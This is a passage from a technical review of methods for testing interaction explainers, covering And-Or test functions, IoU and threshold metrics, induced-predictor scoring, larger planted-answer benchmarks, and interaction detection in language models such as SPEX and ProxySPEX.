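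To avoid false patterns, a user has to set the cut-off above the largest effect given to a pattern that doesn't exist, which is 0.3 in this example. This number should appear beside the smallest true effect, because an IoU of 1 means only that the smallest true effect is larger, not by how much.

Oh reports the largest false score in units of the standard deviation of the model's output. The figures below come from models fitted to data with known interacting pairs. The "Additive data" column covers the one function with no interactions, and the other two columns are averages over the seven functions with interactions.

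| Model | Explainer | AUROC | Largest false score | Same, additive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Oh's method | 0.981 | 0.050 | 0.069 |
| | TreeSHAP-IQ | 0.988 | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| | k-SII | 0.993 | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| XGBoost | Oh's method | 0.989 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| | TreeSHAP-IQ | 0.992 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| | k-SII | 0.992 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Neural network | Oh's method | 0.955 | 0.044 | 0.023 |
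| | k-SII | 0.988 | 0.022 | 0.012 |

On XGBoost, the three explainers have nearly the same AUROC, but the largest false score from Oh's method is 1.5 times that from k-SII. Some of these scores come from small interactions that the models did learn, so a tester who wants to judge the explainer alone should define "false" by the fitted model's exact effects. Because the measure is a maximum, it also tends to grow with the number of candidates, so a value of 0.05 over 28 pairs is not comparable with 0.05 over 1,023 sets.

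Recall of variables and recall of patterns can differ, because a method can find every interacting variable and still miss some of the interactions. Oh hid five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 variables and used a quick screen to pick 12 candidate variables. The screen selected all ten interacting variables every time. When Oh's method then ranked the pairs among those candidates, its top five contained only 61% to 77% of the true pairs.

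### Whether the explainer finds the kind of interaction

An explainer can identify the right variables without showing whether they form an AND or an OR. Oh gives a case in which the interaction value is not enough to tell which. Two variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each counts as true above 0.5. Masking replaces a variable with a random value from the data, so a masked variable is true half the time.

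| Variables kept | OR, both true | AND, $x_1$ true and $x_2$ false |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| {1} | 1 | 0.5 |
| {2} | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 0 |
| pairwise value | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 | 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 |

In the OR, $x_1$ is redundant because $x_2$ already makes the output 1. In the AND, $x_2$ blocks $x_1$, a case that Oh calls "gated". In both cases, the effect of $x_1$ is +0.25 alone and 0 in the presence of $x_2$. The cases differ in the effect of $x_2$ alone, which is +0.25 in the OR and −0.25 in the AND.

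Oh tested how well several methods identified the mechanism on fitted models. A rule that used only the sizes and signs of k-SII's values for $x_1$ and the pair recognised almost every case in which the variables strengthened each other, acted separately or reversed an effect, but none of the redundant or gated cases. It probably scored zero on both because undecided answers got no credit, since always guessing "redundant" would have got all the redundant cases right. Adding the combined effect of all the other variables raised overall accuracy from about 0.50 to between 0.88 and 0.91. Oh's own method, which uses the same three quantities, scored between 0.86 and 0.88.

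With 0/1 variables and a baseline of 0, this particular coincidence disappears. The OR has a pairwise dividend of −1, and the AND has a dividend of 0 because $x_2$ already equals its baseline value. The blocked AND therefore does not appear as a pattern, and a user needs another baseline to see that $x_2$ is blocking $x_1$. For an explainer that returns both AND and OR patterns, the tester should count an answer as correct only if its set and type both match the key.

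Label accuracy depends on the threshold below which an effect counts as zero. Oh compared the labels for a random forest with those for the true function. They agreed in 70% of cases at a threshold of 1% of the output's standard deviation, 95% at 10%, and 97% at 20%. Agreement may have risen partly because more variables received the label "inactive" in both. At the 10% threshold, the F1 score averaged equally over the labels was only 0.86, so a tester should report the accuracy for each label.

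### Scoring an explanation by the predictor it induces

Error on masked inputs tests an explanation on altered copies of the input it explains. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test explanations for tabular data on new rows. They turn each explanation into one curve per variable, which gives the variable's effect at each of its values. The induced predictor adds the curves' values for a new row to a constant. Its score is the $R^2$ between its predictions and the model's. Because the method fits no weights, a second model cannot make up for a poor explanation.

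On 13 real data sets, curves built from Shapley values had an $R^2$ of 0.80, and partial dependence curves, which show the average prediction at each value of a variable, had an $R^2$ of 0.70. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values within each curve, the scores fell to −0.42 and −0.65, so the measure depends on the content of the explanation.

The comparison excluded any data set in which more than 60% of the columns, after encoding, had only two values. The curve for such a column has two points, so a straight line fits it exactly. Every method then produces the same kind of predictor, a weighted sum of the columns, and the comparison can show little about the shapes of the curves. This argument is strongest when the tester refits the weights, because without refitting, a method that halves every slope still scores lower.

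This exclusion rules out most And-Or tests in their usual form, and the predictor's additive form is another obstacle. If each variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best possible sum of single-variable effects has an $R^2$ of 0.67 for an AND of two variables, 0.43 for an AND of three and 0 for an XOR. An explainer could find every interaction without improving its score. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge this limit and mention curves for pairs of variables as an extension, but choosing among the many pairs would bring back the fitting they wanted to avoid.

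For 0/1 functions, a simpler predictor is the list of patterns itself. If the explained input is all 1s and the baseline is 0, every possible input is a masked version of it, so the error on new inputs equals the error on masked inputs. For other explained inputs, the two errors can differ. For $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ with $x_3 = 0$, the correct explanation is {1, 2} alone, but it can fail on new inputs where $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1. The explanation is still correct because it describes only the explained input.

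Some measures do not test the explanation at all. Selbæk and Hammer warn against predicting a new row from the summed Shapley values of nearby rows, because each sum equals the model's output minus a constant, and invented values with the same sums would score just as well. They also degraded explanations and checked whether six measures gave the intact version a better score. Their own measure did so 97% of the time. Two measures that reward concentrating the effect on a few variables did so only 32% and 35% of the time, so a concise explanation is not necessarily correct.

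A tester can check the measures for interactions in the same way. Swapping the effects 3 and 5 in $3x_1 - 2x_2x_3 - x_3x_4x_5 + 5x_4x_6$ leaves the IoU at 1 and the total effect at 5. J drops to 9/13 (about 0.69), and the squared error on masked inputs rises from 0 to 2.

### What a test report should contain

- **The task:** the functions, the distribution of the inputs, the baseline values, the explained output and the full answer key with effects and types. If a tree model gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, log-odds need an artificial limit. Selbæk and Hammer found that such a limit could dominate the result, so the report should state it and the share of predictions it affects.
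- **The model:** whether the explainer ran on a formula, a trained network or a hand-built one, and for a trained network, how closely its masked outputs match the formula's.
- **IoU:** the score for each function, with the values of m, the rule for ties and the number of inputs left out because their key was empty.
- **Effects:** signed Jaccard similarity without the empty set, and the error on the empty set.
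- **Masked inputs:** $R^2$ against the number of patterns kept.
- **Cut-offs:** precision and recall at several cut-offs, the largest false effect and the smallest true one.
- **Kind of interaction:** accuracy for each type, if the explainer reports types.
- **Controls:** the scores of a trivial guesser, of a shuffled explanation and of the explainer on a function without interactions.
- **Spread:** the variation between functions and between training runs. Selbæk and Hammer average their results to one value per data set before any statistical test, because repeated runs on the same data are not independent. By the same reasoning, 1,000 inputs to each of ten networks that learned ten different functions are a sample of ten.

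## Whether success on small functions carries over to real networks

An explainer that finds the right patterns in And-Or functions of 6 to 12 variables may still give a wrong list for an image classifier or a language model, because larger models differ in several ways, any of which could affect the result. People who test explainers on And-Or functions usually want to use them on larger models, and they take success on the small functions as a sign that the lists for larger models are probably right too.

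Explainers may need a different calculation when there are more variables. With ten variables, a program can run the model on all 1,024 masked inputs. With a 256-word review it can't, so users either merge the words into about ten groups or run the model on a sample of the masks. Merging keeps the calculation exact, so a test on a ten-variable formula checks the same program, but the result omits interactions between words in the same group. Sampling keeps the words separate but needs a different algorithm, so a perfect score for the exact calculation is no evidence that sampling works.

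Correlated inputs can't harm an exact explainer that runs on a formula, because dividends don't depend on how the inputs are distributed. They do affect a trained network, which may use one variable in place of another. They also make masked inputs more unusual. Suppose two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.8, as in Oh's one correlated scenario, and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the first is 2, the second is usually near 1.6. Masking replaces the second with its average of 0, but it would be 0 or lower only about 0.4% of the time.

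Masking a variable in a 0/1 formula sets it to false, but photographs have no value that means "absent". FunnyBirds, a 2023 benchmark that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend, avoids this problem by using computer-drawn birds. Parts such as the beak, wings and feet determine which of 50 classes a bird belongs to. Removing a wing reveals the background behind it, and the training images include birds with missing parts, so the masked images resemble the training data. Few real networks train on incomplete inputs, however, so the explainer has an easier task than usual.

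The last difference is that researchers choose how many terms a test function has, but not how many patterns a trained network uses. If a network's output depended on hundreds of patterns of similar strength, a short list would miss most of them.

### Larger tests with planted answers

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 formulas with different numbers of variables and interactions, such as $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + x_4/x_1$. They ran five explainers that return one score per variable. To compare these scores with an interaction, they added up the scores of the variables in it. For example, if a formula has a single term in $x_1$ and $x_2$, the scores of the two variables should add up to that term's contribution.

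The errors of all five explainers grew with the number of variables, the number of interactions and the size of the interactions. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of masked inputs, did best. Exact Shapley values would have made no error here, because the values of the variables in a group always add up to the difference between the group's contribution on this input and its average contribution on the background data, and Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back before comparing. SHAP's growing error must therefore come from how it estimates the values, which isn't tested when the values are calculated exactly on ten variables.

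LIME failed to explain many of the formulas, and the larger ones it could explain were simple, so it appeared to improve as the number of variables grew. A tester should therefore report how often an explainer returns no answer.

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained models with a known additive structure on real data. The figures below are average cosine distances between the true and estimated contributions, where 0 means the estimates are proportional to the true values.

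| Data and model | SHAP | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, sum of smooth curves | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| FICO credit risk, sum of smooth curves | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| FICO credit risk, neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits, image network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

MAPLE, like LIME, fits a simple linear model around each input. Both did badly on models simpler than most networks, and Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that nobody should expect an explainer that fails on such models to succeed on a black box. As with hand-built networks, this kind of test can rule out the explainers that failed, but it gives much weaker support to SHAP.

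In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) made images of 64 by 64 pixels in which the features that determine the class are known. Each image contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, on a noisy background. In the simplest of the four tasks, one class has a T-shape at the top left and the other has an L-shape at the bottom right. In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether the two have the same sign. They trained three kinds of network on 40,000 images per task and ran 16 explainers.

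Most explainers did worse when neighbouring background pixels were correlated. On that background, a simple edge-detection filter beat nearly all of them in the XOR task and in the task where the shapes could move and rotate. The filter finds the shapes because they have sharper edges than the smooth background, so a method can score well on these tasks without using any information about the network.

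The low scores of the explainers are harder to interpret. In a correlated background, a network can use pixels outside the shape to estimate the noise on the shape and subtract it. These pixels, called suppressor variables, have no relation to the label on their own. The answer key contains only the pixels of the shapes, so an explainer loses points for highlighting suppressors even if the network uses them. Clark and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that users often expect an explanation to show what is related to the label. The benchmark therefore tests explainers against the generating function, and an explainer may score low because it correctly describes the fitted network.

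Clark and colleagues accept that a network may use only some of a shape's pixels, so one of their scores doesn't penalise an explainer for leaving some out. It divides the importance that falls on the shapes by the total importance, much like a score from the 2022 benchmark CLEVR-XAI.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid the problem of suppressors by deriving the key from the network. They tested nine explainers on three kinds of data. The bird silhouettes are a version of FunnyBirds without colour. For the time series, they traced the outline of each bird and recorded the distance of each point from the centre, which gave up to 1,251 values. The tabular data have three variables, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, and a neural network learned whether a weighted sum of their sines exceeds 0.6. These are the average overlaps between true and estimated importance, where 1 is a perfect match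 and a dash means that they did not run the explainer on those data:

| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
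| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

No explainer was best on all three kinds of data. KernelSHAP, the sampling version of SHAP, failed almost completely on the time series, where it treated every time step as a separate variable. T-SHAP, which scores stretches of the series, did much better. The choice of variables can therefore matter as much as the choice of explainer.

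The gradient's near-perfect score on the tabular data follows almost directly from the answer key, which defines a variable's true importance as the change in the network's output when the variable drops by 0.01. For such a small step, the change is almost exactly 0.01 times the gradient, so the gradient and the key give nearly the same proportions. The explainers with a baseline of 0 measure the effect of a much larger change, and they score lower for the same reason SI does on Add-Mul functions.

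None of these answer keys lists interactions. In the XOR images, a perfect answer highlights the pixels of both shapes but doesn't show that the class depends on the two together. The key for the birds gives each part one number, found by removing that part alone. If either the beak or the wings were enough for the network to recognise a class, removing one would change nothing, so both would count as unimportant.

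IoU scores from different papers are often not comparable because the papers compute IoU differently. For images, it usually compares the highlighted pixels with the pixels of the true region, whereas the And-Or tests compare the explainer's list of variable sets with the true list. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) computes the IoU between the variables in a true effect and those in each estimated effect that overlaps with it, then averages the results. An explainer that returns {1, 2, 3} for the true pattern {1, 2, 3, 4} scores 3/4 on this measure and 0 in an And-Or test.

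### Real networks have few strong patterns, and many of them recur

Researchers who apply dividends to real networks can check whether the list of patterns is short and whether the same patterns appear elsewhere, but they have no correct list to compare it with. Most of this work comes from one group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

Li and Zhang examined networks trained on tables, images and 3D point clouds. They called a pattern strong if its effect was more than 5% of the largest effect on that input, and found about 20 to 80 strong patterns per input. With a stricter cut-off of 10%, the 30 to 100 most frequent patterns in a class usually covered 60% to 80% of the strong patterns on each input. A pattern also tended to push the output in the same direction across the inputs where it was strong. Average agreement was usually above 80%, on a measure with a minimum of 50%.

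They then compared pairs of networks trained for the same task. Of the strong patterns in one network, 50% to 95% were also strong in the other, and the share rose when they considered only the strongest. Pairs of random lists shared less than 5%.

That control is too easy to beat. Li and Zhang drew the random lists from all possible sets, and most of those are large. With ten variables, there are 1,024 sets but only 55 with one or two variables. Two random lists of 30 sets share about 3% of their sets if drawn from all 1,024, but 55% if drawn from those 55. Two networks whose lists contain mostly small sets could therefore overlap a lot without having learned the same thing. A better control would use random lists with the same number of sets of each size as the real lists.

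One point in favour of the evidence is that the measures change with what the network has learned. When Li and Zhang gave some training inputs random labels or added noise to the inputs, fewer patterns recurred. When they coloured all the birds in a data set blue and all the backgrounds red, the networks relied less on patterns of several variables, because colour alone was enough. Dividends reproduce every masked output in all these cases, so recurrence adds information beyond that match.

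But recurrence can't reveal an error that affects every network in the same way. With the wrong baseline value of 1, two networks that had learned $w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ perfectly would produce the same short list of effects, including false ones on {p} and {q}.

Chen and colleagues report agreement between networks, but part of it comes from their method, which favours shared patterns. They also found that networks are more likely to share small patterns than large ones.

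In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trace the same difference to training. In three image networks and a small language network, the effects of small patterns carried over from training inputs to new inputs better than those of large patterns. When training continued until the networks overfitted, large patterns with cancelling positive and negative effects appeared, but only on some inputs. These inputs were quite different in networks whose early layers started from different random values, even when the networks performed similarly.

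And-Or tests often use clauses with only two or three variables, the kind of pattern that recurs most reliably. A user investigating a strange prediction may well be looking at an input with large, cancelling patterns, where a test on short clauses gives the weakest evidence that the explainer works.

### Proofs that the list should be short

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove an upper bound on the number of strong patterns under three conditions:

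- No pattern has more than M variables, where M is smaller than the number of variables n.
- On average, the output rises as more variables are unmasked.
- The output doesn't fall too quickly under masking. If m variables are unmasked and their number drops to m′, at least the fraction $(m'/m)^p$ of the average output remains, for some constant p.

The bound grows like a power of n, whereas the number of possible sets doubles with each variable. The exponent is p plus a correction term. Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the second condition on 1,000 sentences with three language models, using ten words from each sentence as variables, and compared the bound with the actual number of patterns above 5% of the largest effect:

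| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet the second condition | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average number of strong patterns | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 |
| Average upper bound | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |

All three models had far fewer strong patterns than the 1,024 possible. Sentences that failed the proof's second condition had more, but still only 43 to 80 on average. This suggests that the list of strong patterns can be short even when the proof doesn't apply.

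The proof itself provides little information about functions this small. For the comparison, Ren, Gao and colleagues set M to 9, so with ten variables the first condition excludes only patterns involving all ten. The function $x_1$ OR $x_2$ OR … OR $x_9$ on ten variables meets this condition because it has no ten-variable pattern. Its average output rises from 0.9 with one variable unmasked to 1 with two or more, and it meets the third condition with p = 1. Yet it has 511 non-zero dividends, all of size 1. The bound allows this because its correction term can be large.

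Ren, Gao and colleagues list large ORs among the exceptions, along with random noise in the output, periodic functions and tasks such as judging whether a row of bits has an odd number of 1s. They suggest treating a large OR as a single concept and removing it before computing dividends.

The bound also weakens when positive and negative effects cancel, because it depends on the share that remains after cancellation. If a quarter remains, the bound is four times as high as without cancellation. Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this share and found averages of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks. It was above 0.1 for 96.6% of the language inputs and 86.9% of the image inputs. They had no theory that predicts these values, so this part of the argument still rests on observation.

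Short lists and recurrence together suggest that, for inputs of about ten variables, the strongest dividends compactly describe how the output responds to masking, and that many of them are stable properties of the task. This evidence doesn't show that the baseline is right or that a user who reads the list understands how the network works. Li and Zhang themselves write that it is still hard to call these patterns an essential explanation of a network.

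### Language models with hundreds of inputs

Since 2025, researchers have searched for interactions in much longer inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles up to about 1,000 words or sentences. In one example, the review "Her acting never fails to impress", a method that scores single words gives "never" and "fails" positive scores, whereas SPEX detects that they interact as a double negative.

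SPEX doesn't compute dividends. It uses the Fourier transform, which gives each set T the coefficient

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(x_S).$$

Each Fourier coefficient is an average over all masked inputs, with a minus sign for those that keep an odd number of T's variables. An earlier algorithm that relied on dividends failed in practice because small errors in the outputs grew too large, so Kang and colleagues chose Fourier coefficients instead. This failure independently confirms a weakness that Chen and colleagues had proved. If every output of a ten-variable model has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise has standard deviation 5.7σ in a five-variable dividend and σ/32 in any Fourier coefficient.

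The cost is that a single AND no longer appears as a single pattern. These are the two descriptions of $x_1x_2x_3$ with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Set | Dividend | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1/8 |
| each single variable | 0 | −1/8 |
| each pair | 0 | 1/8 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | −1/8 |

With a key of {1, 2, 3}, a tester who ranks Fourier coefficients by size has a seven-way tie and an average IoU of 1/7, although the description is exact. The tester should convert the coefficients to dividends first, using

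$$w_S = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T).$$

The factor $2^{|S|}$ brings back the amplification of errors, so long patterns become less reliable in the conversion.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. It runs the language model on random masks of the input, trains boosted decision trees to predict the output from the mask, and reads the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough to match the accuracy of using all the coefficients. The method relies on a hierarchy that Butler and colleagues observed in real models. In more than 80% of cases, when a set of variables has a strong coefficient, the sets with one variable fewer do too.

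The table for $x_1x_2x_3$ suggests a partial explanation. A lone AND has equal coefficients on all its subsets, so it shows a perfect hierarchy even though no smaller group of its variables has any effect. The hierarchy helps find patterns quickly, but it doesn't show that the language model combines words step by step.

Neither paper has a correct list of interactions for real language models to check its own lists against, so both rely on indirect tests. One test is to predict the model's output on new random masks. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate, measured by $R^2$, than a method that gives each word a separate weight. This is good evidence that interactions matter in these models. But a random mask of a 256-word review keeps 112 to 144 words 95% of the time, so the test uses reviews with about half their words missing and practically never the full review that the user wants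 explained.

Another test is to remove the words that the explanation ranks as most influential and measure how much the output changes. Removing only a few words keeps the input closer to the original. On all four data sets in the ProxySPEX paper, removing the words ProxySPEX chose changed the output more than removing those chosen by the single-word method. However, the test scores only the choice of words, not how the explainer groups them.

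Kang and colleagues also used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require several sentences, which human annotators marked. They scored each explainer by finding the share of marked sentences in each of its strongest interactions and averaging those shares. An explainer that returned two marked sentences as separate single-sentence effects would get a perfect score, even though it had missed that the model needs both. The annotators marked what people need to answer the question, which may differ from what the model used.

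Butler and colleagues used functions with known answers to choose the type of model that imitates the language model. The functions were sums of "staircases" such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, and boosted trees did much better on them than the alternatives. Staircases have exactly the hierarchy that the method assumes, so they are an easy case for it. A harder test would add an XOR of three variables, whose only Fourier coefficient besides the constant belongs to the full set. Decision trees choose one variable at a time, and no variable in this XOR helps until the tree has split on the other two.

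A newer approach plants known interactions in real data. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) studies how attributes of a persona, such as gender identity and sexual orientation, combine to change a language model's answers. Its benchmark starts from real answers by Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 8B. It rebuilds each answer as the overall average plus the average shift for each of the persona's six attribute values, then adds back the remainder with a random sign. The resulting data keep the separate effects of the attributes and realistic noise but contain no interaction. The benchmark leaves some data sets this way to reveal false alarms and plants interactions in others.

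The same idea works for input words, without retraining. A tester can wrap a language model in a few lines of code that add a constant c to its output whenever words 3, 17 and 40 are all unmasked. The dividends of a sum of functions are the sums of their dividends, so the dividend of {3, 17, 40} rises by exactly c and no other dividend changes. The tester then runs the explainer with and without the addition and checks whether the two lists differ in that way.

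The result is guaranteed for an explainer that computes dividends exactly, but it is a real test at full size for one that samples, such as ProxySPEX. Lowering c shows how weak a pattern can be before the explainer misses it. The test covers only the planted pattern, a clean AND, and the patterns a network learns for itself may be harder to find.
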